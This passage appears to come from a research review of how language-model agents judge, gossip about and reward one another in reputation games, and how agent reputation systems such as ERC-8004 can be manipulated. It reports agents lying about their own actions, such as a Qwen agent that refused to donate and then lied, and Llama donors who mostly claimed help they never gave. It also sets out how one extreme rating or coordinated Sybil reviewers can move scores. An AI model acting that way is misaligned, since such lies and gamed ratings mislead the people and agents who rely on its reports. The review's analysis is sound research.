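Context had a larger effect. When the prompt described a concrete need and spelled out the cost and benefit of helping, models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient than when it left both vague. Verdicts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small were fairly stable, while those from Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B varied a good deal. Two observers running the same model could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same refusal if their logs contain different descriptions of it.

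Some models often declined to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 did so mainly when the donor had refused to help, and the percentages above exclude those cases. An agent relying on such a model would presumably keep its old opinion of the donor, as if it had never seen the act.

### Steering the rule by prompt

Pires and colleagues also added one of four instructions to the prompts and repeated the test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the average change in the share of "good" verdicts, in percentage points.

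| Instruction to the model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider what would happen if everyone judged this way | −22 | −1 | −19 | −10 |
| Consider what you would have done as the donor | −11 | −1 | −8 | +6 |
| Consider whether the verdict rewards cooperation and discourages refusal | −7 | 0 | −14 | −16 |
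| Consider that the verdict affects others' choices and the goal is to maximise cooperation | −1 | +1 | +12 | −9 |

Llama 3.1 8B accounts for most of the first column. When asked to imagine everyone judging as it did, it approved of 2% of donors that helped a good recipient, down from 85%. The second instruction raised Phi-4's approval of refusing a bad recipient from 53% to 84%, close to Simple Standing, but lowered Qwen's from 21% to 14%. An operator cannot assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

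The instruction to maximise cooperation had the most consistent effect, moving the models towards Image Scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping a bad recipient rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing to help one fell from 70% to 44%. This shift may suit agents with private opinions, but it is harmful when opinions are public. The most direct way to set a rule would be to specify the verdict for each case, but none of the four instructions did this.

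### Tests of newer models

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* reports an attempt to teach models some of the theory. Between September and December 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged players in a three-person game. Each player could contribute to a common pot, which grew and was then split equally among all three. Stable cooperation in this game requires a good player to withhold its contribution when exactly one of the other two is bad, and requires observers to approve of this.

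Without guidance, both models approved of nearly all contributions and disapproved of nearly all refusals, much as Image Scoring does. One longer prompt summarised what the leading eight have in common, and another set the goal of sustaining cooperation while deterring free riders and explained that withholding help can be acceptable. With either prompt, the models more often approved of a refusal when both of the other players were bad. When only one was bad, they approved in a minority of cases.

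That second case matters more because a rare defector in a mostly good population usually meets two good players, each of whom then faces one good partner and one bad one. If observers would condemn both for withholding, the defector keeps benefiting from their contributions. The paper concludes that the models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation in the long run. Its prompts may have contributed to this result because they described contributing as voluntarily shouldering a burden for the group, although they labelled the two actions X and Y to avoid loaded words.

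Other recent studies test action rules, meaning how models act on a reputation they are given. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small open models play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger with a public score. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high scorers than with low scorers, and the gap was 37 points for the two ordinary instruction-following models. Telling a model that future partners would see its choice raised cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 points among the other two. Every refusal to cooperate lowered the score by one, whoever the recipient was, so the experiment could not show whether these models would excuse a justified refusal.

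Larger models also respond to reputations. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds against a scripted partner whose reputation supposedly came from a questionnaire. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 relied mainly on the partner's moves and reputation, while older models also gave some weight to the partner's facial expressions.

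In Chen (2026), *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, agents divided points among themselves, a member of their own group and an outsider. When the insider had been stingy and the outsider generous, the four smallest of 15 OpenAI models favoured the insider and the other 11 favoured the outsider. Those 11 thus gave more weight to an individual's record than to a group label, as any reputation rule requires. Wording also mattered, since for some of the smaller models, rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the favouritism that shared history had produced.

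None of these three studies tested how a 2026 model judges a donor that refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation, the case on which the older models disagreed most.

### Whether copies make the same mistakes

The simulations by Pires and colleagues treat private opinions as independent, even though every agent consults the same model. GPT-4o approved of refusing a bad recipient in 69% of prompts, so two independent observers would disagree on 43% of such refusals. But the models answered at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all randomness, so the 69% reflects variation between prompts. Two copies given the same description of an act would almost always agree, including when both were wrong.

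Studies of other tasks have measured how far mistakes overlap. They use the error correlation, which is 1 if two models err on exactly the same questions and 0 if their errors coincide no more often than chance would produce. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave small open models questions with one true and one false answer. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. If n agents have an error correlation of ρ, together they carry as much information as

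n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent agents. By this measure, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent agents, and adding more copies hardly helps.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found even more overlap in 2.5 million numerical estimates from 15 open models. The correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Copies of a model shared its typical error on each question, and the rest of each copy's error was random noise unrelated to the other copies' noise.

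Stronger models are right more often, but their remaining mistakes can overlap heavily. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reported that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

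Choosing models from several developers does little to prevent this overlap. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), two Claude judges gave the same label to 81% of about 51,000 messages, and agreed with each other no more than with judges from other developers. Models from a single developer can also differ. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes two groups among four OpenAI judges, with one group placing an agent's mistake earlier in its work than the other did.

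### What shared errors do to opinion correlation

Two observers that make the same mistake still agree about the donor, so shared errors raise opinion correlation, which every stable cooperative rule needs.

The effect of shared errors depends on the judging rule. If each observer has an error rate of μ and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that exactly one of two observers misjudges an act is 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ). Under Stern Judging, any chance above zero eventually leads observers to disagree about half of all agents, so shared errors only delay this disagreement.

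Under Simple Standing, shared errors bring a lasting improvement. Suppose that a share ρ of errors is common to all observers and the rest are independent. Only the independent errors lead donors into refusals that others condemn. An unconditional cooperator avoids those refusals, so its reputation is better than a follower's by (1 − ρ)μ. In return, it gives extra help in a share (2 − ρ)μ of its turns as donor. It therefore does better than followers only when

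b/c > (2 − ρ)/(1 − ρ).

When errors are independent, this equals the limit of 2 that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki derived. The table shows the results of both calculations for the measured correlations, assuming everyone watches every act and intended help never fails. The Stern Judging column uses an error rate of 1% and shows disagreement after each agent has acted 50 times.

| Observers | Error correlation | Disagreement under Stern Judging | Simple Standing keeps out unconditional cooperators if b/c is |
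|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 43% | below 2 |
| Different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 35% | below 2.7 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 29% | below 3.3 |
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 24% | below 4.1 |
| Copies making numerical estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 8% | below 12 |

With b/c = 3, Simple Standing needs an error correlation of at least 0.5, which the three leading models reach and the different small models do not. These correlations come from trivia, preference and estimation tasks, and verdicts on donors could overlap more or less than answers to those tasks. The models in those tasks also answered identical questions, whereas two copies that disagree about a recipient receive different prompts and may therefore make different mistakes.

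The calculation also assumes that all observers follow one rule, which is doubtful in a population that mixes models. The verdicts that Pires and colleagues collected imply that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku disagree about at least 55% of refusals to help a bad recipient, and that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B disagree about at least 73% of decisions to help one, however similar the models' mistakes are. Encounters with bad recipients are rare while most agents have good reputations, but they become common when a population needs to recover. Agents built on different models would therefore need an explicit common rule or published verdicts.

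Operators can influence how much their agents' errors overlap. Changes that make observers agree more also make it harder for them to correct one another. In tests by Begin and colleagues, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the error correlation between copies of the same model from 0.85 to 0.54, and giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Training on human preferences, a standard step in making models helpful, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model.

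Copies of the same model keep their shared errors even after discussion. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. Asking more copies will therefore not correct the reputation of an agent whose acts the model consistently misreads.

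## Whether gossip keeps language-model agents cooperating

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents help one another when they also decide what to say about each other, which verdicts on single acts cannot show. The agents played the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and the messages they wrote were the only reputation system.

### Public messages as the only reputation system

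Each population had nine agents running the same model. Each pair met once, for a total of 36 encounters, so no agent could repay another directly. Each agent was the donor four times. Only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did. The recipient then sent everyone a short message about it in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical.

Before each decision, agents read the whole message log and a private memory of their own encounters. The prompt described them as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. It also specified that the game would continue indefinitely and that a payoff in the next round was worth 99% as much as one now (a discount factor of 0.99). A control group played without messages.

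The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. The last three columns come from variations in which agents also had messages.

| Model | No messages | Messages | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.1 | Known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% | 0% |
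| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |

Without messages, six of the eight models never helped. With them, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100%. The averages for Gemini and Qwen have standard errors of more than 20 percentage points, so some runs came close to full cooperation while others had almost none.

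Messages also helped in a simulated market, where six sellers chose the quality of their goods and six buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. Agents running on GPT-4o Mini earned about the same with or without reviews.

### How much the future matters

Zhu and colleagues show that public messages can make helping worthwhile if the discount factor is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini followed this prediction closely, mostly helping at a discount factor of 0.5 and almost never at 0.1. Other models followed it less closely. GPT-4o Mini always helped at both values, and Llama 4 Maverick helped more often at 0.1 than at 0.5.

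Telling agents that the game would end after 36 rounds had an even larger effect, although the length of the games did not change. No agent has a selfish reason to help in the last round, so earning a good reputation in the round before brings no benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Five models stopped helping altogether, o4-mini helped 2% of the time, and only GPT-4o Mini kept cooperating at nearly the same rate.

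Gossip therefore gives an agent a reason to help only if the agent expects to need help later. An agent created for a single task may know exactly when it will stop needing help, and the models that reasoned best about incentives stopped helping soonest.

### What the words add

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version, the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. In another, agents had to work out the meaning. The last column below comes from a separate test in which donors could also publish their own account of their actions.

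| Model | Messages | Digits, meaning explained | Digits, meaning not explained | Messages and donors' own accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
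| Qwen3 235B | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% |
| Average | 86% | 77% | 43% | 58% |

Explaining what the digits meant raised o4-mini's cooperation from 20% to 99%. One o4-mini agent refused to help because, according to its recorded reasoning, nothing guaranteed that anyone would read a signal as a good reputation. Written praise and criticism avoid this problem because models learn the meaning of such words in training.

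Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits cannot fully replace messages, because four models cooperated less with digits than with messages, even when the digits' meaning was explained. But each model had only five runs, and none of the four declines is much larger than its standard error. The evidence that agents need to agree on what a signal means is much stronger than the evidence that they need words.

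Other parts of the design mattered less on average, though their effects on individual models were sometimes large. The main prompts also explained how to reason about equilibria, and removing that explanation lowered average cooperation only from 86% to 83%. When agents could no longer store reflections on past rounds, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 stopped helping, while Gemini's cooperation rose from 60% to 98%.

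### Shared information rather than private judgment

These results support the view that agents must share their opinions, but they provide little evidence about private judgment. The setup was close to public assessment with a single witness, because recipients saw every act correctly, all agents read the same log, and all ran the same model at a temperature of zero. Only differences in their private memories could make their opinions differ.

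Suppose Gita refuses to help Finn because he has refused others. In most of the theory, observers with no stake in the matter decide whether she was justified, but in this experiment only Finn, the recipient, reports what she did, and he has just missed out on 5. This case never arises in a population that always cooperates. Zhu and colleagues do not report how other agents treated donors like Gita, so we cannot tell from their results which assessment rule the agents followed.

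Their proof has a gap at the same point. It uses a strategy in which recipients truthfully report every refusal and donors refuse to help any agent reported for refusing. As under Image Scoring, a donor that punishes a reported agent loses its own good reputation, so it does better to help if it values future payoffs. A rule like Simple Standing would repair the proof, and the public log contains enough information to apply it.

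### Defectors and liars

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped and never sent messages. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. Most criticised it, the reasoning models more harshly than the chat models.

In a harder test, two agents never helped, falsely praised each other and made false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the other agents still earned more on average than these two. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking public reports against their own experience. The attack may have been weaker than it sounds, because if each pair still met only once and only recipients sent messages, the two attackers had only one chance to praise each other.

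Agents also sent false reports without being told to. A Gemini agent thanked a donor for helping when the donor had refused, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor that had helped it. These two models cooperated least in the main experiment, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether false reports were the cause.

Letting donors describe their own acts reduced cooperation more. It fell from 94% to 15% with Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi K2 and from 69% to zero with Qwen3. Llama's donors helped in 15% of rounds and told the truth in the same share, which suggests that they nearly always claimed to have helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, however, kept helping and always told the truth, and o4-mini did so almost as consistently.

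One Qwen agent refused to donate and lied about it. It said it expected the recipient to contradict its claim, but thought later agents would be unsure whom to believe. Zhu and colleagues describe cooperation as robust for most models in this test, but three of the eight largely stopped cooperating when donors could dispute the recipient's account, even though every recipient could still report the truth.

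### Accurate records without gossip

An earlier experiment used accurate records instead of messages. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play 12 rounds without meeting the same partner twice. Donors could give away any share of their resources, and the recipient received twice that amount. Before deciding, a donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the agent it gave to had given in the round before that, and the same information for one more step back.

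After each game, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of the five runs. With GPT-4o, it declined slightly in all five. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then collapsed. Small differences at the start may have decided the outcome for Claude. In the three runs where cooperation grew, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that groups below some threshold of initial generosity cannot recover, though five runs are too few to establish such a threshold.

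Information about the recipient's earlier partners seemed to matter. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less with Claude, and Gemini's gains disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that donors learn from longer histories how generous the population is in general. Agents could also have been excusing refusals to help ungenerous partners, as second-order rules do, but that explanation fits less well with a strategy chosen at random from Claude's tenth generation. That strategy did the reverse, giving more to a recipient whose own partner had been generous. If a recipient had given away 30%, it received about 13 percentage points more when its partner had given 80% than when its partner had given 10%.

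In a variant, donors could also punish recipients by giving up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Cooperation rose further with Claude but fell sharply with Gemini, whose agents punished in 14% of encounters. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06%, or about four times in all five runs, so the punishments can hardly explain the improvement. Chance or the threat of punishment might explain it instead.

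It is also unclear whether cooperation grew because generous agents did better. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that newcomers may instead change strategies in a particular direction when they rewrite them. Vallinder and Hughes raise the same possibility, since new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Separating the two effects would require a comparison in which survival does not depend on success.

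### Agents that learn from rewards

Reinforcement-learning agents provide a better test than language models of whether incentives alone can sustain cooperation. They adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive, and they can start without the ideas about praise, blame and fairness that language models learn in training.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* studies whether one learner can work out how to act and what to report in an established population. Donations and reports are numbers from 0 to 1. The learner models how each other agent behaves, then calculates how a small change in its own conduct would affect their opinions, their later donations and finally its own payoff.

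In the main test, the learner faced two agents with fixed behaviour. One never helped, while the other helped more when both its own reputation and its partner's were good, so the learner could gain by praising the second agent. The learner came to donate and praise selectively, and earned 99% of the payoff of full cooperation. Standard learning methods earned 69% to 80% and ended up treating everyone the same.

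That success depended partly on repeat meetings. When each agent could be a donor to each of the others only once, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the payoff from full cooperation. It still considered recipients' reputations when deciding whether to help, but it gave everyone the same report. Praising an agent it would not meet again brought little benefit, so the learner had almost no reason to report accurately in the conditions where indirect reciprocity is supposed to replace direct reciprocity. Zhu and colleagues' agents also had no incentive to report accurately, so their useful reports may owe more to their training than to self-interest.

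The other agents' assessment rule can also affect what the learner reports. When they used a first-order rule, judging donors only by their acts, the learner praised everyone, because agents with better reputations received more and gave more in return. According to one part of the paper, the learner's reports came close to the truth when the others used Simple Standing or Stern Judging, which are second-order rules. That would be another argument against first-order rules, since they would reward inflated praise. But a summary table in the same paper lists the learned reports under both second-order rules as constant, so the evidence is uncertain.

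In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) studied a population of 15 learning agents. Each round, the agents were randomly divided into groups of five, and each chose whether to cooperate with the rest of its group. Observers thought better of agents that cooperated and worse of agents that exploited cooperators, then averaged their opinions with those of other agents within a set distance. Across ten runs, agents cooperated about 95% of the time with reputations and consistently defected without them. Changing how far gossip reached made little difference, perhaps because agents observed so much of the population directly.

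Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, which ranges from −1 to 1, directly to its reward. Among cooperators, an agent that always defects earns 3 and has a reputation of −1, for a total of 2. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 and has a reputation of 1, for a total of 3. Cooperation is therefore the better choice even if nobody treats agents with bad reputations differently, so their result does not show that indirect reciprocity works.

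Gossip mattered more in their second game, Harvest, where ten agents gathered apples that grew back only if some remained nearby. Agents could temporarily remove one another from play. Reputation more than doubled the harvest, and wider gossip made agents better at preserving the apples and at targeting agents with bad reputations. But sharing opinions with everyone made the rewards less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that agents with bad reputations were repeatedly removed and had little chance to recover. Limiting gossip to nearby agents kept most of the benefits without this inequality. All agents reported their opinions truthfully, so neither game tested the effects of lying.

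*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* does not model gossip and gives each agent a single public reputation. In its Image Scoring simulation, 100 agents started out always defecting and learned only how to treat recipients with good reputations. Helping gave the recipient b = 5 and took c = 1 from the helper, and agents had a 90% chance of seeing a recipient's reputation. Across 100 runs, they typically learned to help.

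For this restricted choice, discrimination is stable when

discount factor × chance of seeing the recipient's reputation > c/b.

Donors treat recipients with unknown reputations as good, so a bad reputation does less harm when fewer donors can see it. With b/c = 5 and very patient agents, donors need to see the reputation only slightly more than one time in five to sustain cooperation. Other simulations in the paper started with defectors and reached each of the leading eight strategies. Hilbe and colleagues found that defectors were hard to displace when opinions were private, so these results support shared reputations more than any particular assessment rule.

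### What small groups and short games leave untested

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, each agent was a donor only four times, too few for the failures predicted by theory to develop. If the agents had instead judged privately under Stern Judging, with everyone watching every act and misjudging 1% of them, two observers would disagree about only 7% of agents after four acts each, compared with 43% after 50. Under Image Scoring with 5% of attempts to help failing, about 81% of agents would still have a good reputation after four turns, but fewer than half would after 14. Both rules could therefore appear to work in a game this short.

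The game is also too short to show the slow spread of unconditional cooperators. Under Simple Standing with 1% assessment errors, an unconditional cooperator would earn only about 0.12 more than a follower, out of a total of about 16 for the whole game. Vallinder and Hughes let strategies compete over ten generations, but their records contained no errors. An experiment on private judgment would need agents that see different acts, sometimes misread them, and play long enough for their disagreements to spread.

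With nine agents, the full log of 36 messages fits in a prompt, but for larger populations, Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages relevant to the current partner. If Gita saw only messages about Finn, she could learn that he refused Hugo, but not what reputation Hugo had at the time. This would push her towards a first-order rule, whatever rule her developers intended.

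## How agents can manipulate a reputation system

Nearly every result so far treats wrong reports as accidents. Accidental errors are about as likely to hurt one agent as another, and further observations tend to correct them. But a lying agent can choose its target and repeat the same falsehood whenever asked, so collecting more reports may only make the falsehood look better supported.

### Gossip with liars

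*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) added liars to a model of private opinions and gossip. Agents asked randomly chosen peers about third parties and adopted the answers. Each agent used one of four reporting strategies: tell the truth, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or reverse every opinion. At the start, 80% of the 100 agents were honest and 80% treated good and bad recipients differently. Both the reporting strategies and the way agents treated recipients could then evolve.

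Each assessment rule was tested in 1,700 simulations with b/c between 1 and 5. After 10,000 generations, cooperation survived in 96 runs under Simple Standing, 89 under Shunning, 2 under Image Scoring and none under Stern Judging. Even these low counts rest on a lenient definition of survival, because a run counted as a collapse only if the original discriminators had died out and cooperation had fallen below 5%. Starting with 90% honest agents and 90% discriminators made little difference. The ranking of the rules is less reliable than the finding that cooperation usually collapsed, since followers of Image Scoring and Shunning in this model gave up some of their own payoff to punish bad recipients instead of just refusing to help them.

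Cooperation collapsed because agents gained and lost nothing by what they said about others, so selection did not favor honesty and the share of liars drifted at random. With b/c = 3, discriminating is worthwhile only while fewer than one reputation in three is wrong, the same limit as under public assessment. Occasional mistakes make far fewer reputations wrong than that, but drift can produce enough liars to exceed the limit.

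Honest agents add to the damage by passing on lies they believe. Suppose one agent in ten reverses every report it passes on. A report that has passed through five randomly chosen agents is right 66% of the time, and one that has passed through ten is right 55% of the time.

Számadó and colleagues identify three conditions that could keep reports honest: the speaker and listener share an interest, the speaker loses by lying, or the listener can check the report. None of these holds by default between strangers who meet once. Zhu and colleagues exposed language-model agents to two colluders, but those agents could at least compare public reports with their own experience.

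Agents in a market may lie to win business, unlike the liars in the 2016 model, which had no particular aim. In *Internet 3.0*, Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) propose a system for ranking agents and expect some agents to invent successes, hide failures or call one another repeatedly to look popular. They propose auditing 1% to 5% of records at random and penalising false ones. To deter a lie, the penalty must be about 100 times the gain from lying if 1% of records are audited, or 20 times if 5% are. Penalties that large work only on agents that have that much to lose and cannot avoid the penalty by taking a new name.

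### What ERC-8004 records

The best evidence on manipulation comes from ERC-8004, the open blockchain standard for agent identity and feedback. It has been live since 29 January 2026 and has three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a transferable token that can link to a file describing the agent and its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback as a number with two free-form labels, and can link to a file with evidence such as proof of payment.
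- The Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three. In the table below, a Sybil is a reviewer that appears to belong to a coordinated group.

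| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
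| Rated agents left with no feedback without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. Registrations had grown to more than 550,000 by October, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents on that blockchain, all registered within eight hours. They belonged to 394 wallets, and only 72 of the agents had a description that Liu could retrieve and read. One address had written 645 of the agents' 980 feedback records.

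Concentrated ownership of agent identities does not prove fraud. On Base, for example, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

Reviewers who give no evidence may still have dealt with the agent they reviewed, because ERC-8004 makes evidence optional. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of transfer used by x402, a payment system for agents. Only 6.2% had. The others could have paid from a different wallet or by another method, but a buyer can't tell this from their feedback.

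### Why one rating can move an average

ERC-8004 sets no common scale for feedback, so the number in a record may be a rating out of 100, a rating out of 5 or an agent's revenue in dollars. Its built-in summary takes a plain average of whichever records the caller selects.

Suppose Finn has n ratings with an average of m. An attacker can move his average to any target t with a single rating of

(n + 1)t − nm.

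If Finn has 100 ratings of 95, one rating of −9,500 lowers his average to zero. The registry would accept this rating because it allows values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 helps a little, because an attacker would then need six ratings of zero to push Finn's average below 90. The median, or middle rating, is much harder to move, and would still be 95 after 99 ratings of zero. Without limits on the range, one extreme rating can move an average however many honest ratings there are, but to control a median, an attacker needs about as many ratings as the honest reviewers have given.

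This protects Finn because he has many honest ratings, but the average rated agent had only 2.0 feedback records on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. If an agent has four honest ratings of 70, five false ratings of 100 raise its median to 100, while it would take eight such ratings to raise its average even to 90. A median can therefore be easier to inflate than a bounded average when honest ratings are scarce.

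Extra ratings are also cheap. The median fee for leaving feedback was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Among ratings that seemed to use a scale of 100, one top rating was enough to lift the median agent past 90 on each blockchain. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 through x402, or 259 times the fee. Such small payments limit the damage for now, but the fee would stay the same if agents handled far more money.

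### What the Sybil test can establish

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to fund it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's funding back to its source and flagged reviewers that shared a source, including reviewers on different blockchains. They did not count funding by smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

A shared funding source shows that reviewers are connected, but not that one party controls them. An exchange may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet, and a platform may fund wallets for its users. The test can also miss an attacker that funds each wallet from a different source. The true share of Sybils could therefore be lower or higher than the share in the table.

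The largest groups also look suspicious because their members reviewed many agents one after another, repeating the same scores and labels. One reviewer on Base left 1,181 records about a single agent. But automated feedback may still be accurate, since common labels such as "liveness" and "reachable" describe technical checks that a monitoring service could legitimately repeat.

Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, flagged reviewers raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BSC and hardly changed it on Base. The test therefore gives buyers good reason not to count flagged reviews as independent, but it does not identify which ones are lies.

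The ERC-8004 specification warns that unfiltered summaries are open to Sybil attacks and leaves callers to choose which reviewers to include. According to Xiong and colleagues, services to help them choose do not yet exist.

### Ratings that follow the buyer's own payments

Sybils matter less inside one organisation, which can decide who receives an identity. They are hardest to control in settings where agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls open environments.

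Xiong and colleagues recommend that each review refer to a payment or another verifiable interaction. This alone would not stop an attacker from paying its own agent, because the attacker keeps the money and loses only the fee. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by counting only payments that connect to the buyer's own payments.

Suppose Gita has paid Hugo for a service, and Ivan has paid both Hugo and Finn. Gita can then learn something about Finn through Hugo and Ivan. An attacker that wants to promote Finn can create a thousand fake identities like Ivan and have them pay Finn, but they must also pay Hugo, who is honest and keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that Finn's rating, measured in dollars, cannot exceed what the attacker pays to outsiders like Hugo, however many identities it uses.

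They tested the method on 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million in total, with a median payment of one cent. For 813 buyers that later paid a provider for the first time, they checked how often each method had ranked that provider first. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to promote a fake provider to all 813 buyers.

| Method | Correct provider ranked first | Attacker's cost to rank first | Attacker's cost to reach the top 25 |
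|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of a provider's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Count customers that share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicts purchases about as well as the second method but costs 23 times as much to manipulate. That cost, $8,259, is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. An attacker who targets only the largest buyer can reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

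The test measures what buyers chose, which may differ from what served them well. A payment counts in a provider's favour even if the buyer regretted it, so no provider can earn a bad reputation. The 813 buyers were fewer than 1% of all buyers in the sample, most of which made no further payment in the following month. A buyer with no past payments gets no ratings.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. By the paper's definitions, an attacker that has sold Gita even one cheap, genuine service can use the provider that made the sale in place of Hugo. The attacker's invented customers then pay only the attacker, so raising Finn's rating costs little more than fees.

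### Limits on what a wrong reputation can cost

Zhang and colleagues try to limit the loss when a reputation is false. In AgentValve, agents trust one another with fixed amounts of money. Gita can pay Finn only if chains of agents between them have enough unused trust to cover the payment. The payment ties up that trust until she reports how the deal went. If she is satisfied, the trust becomes available again and she also trusts Finn directly with the same amount. If she reports a failure, the trust is used up.

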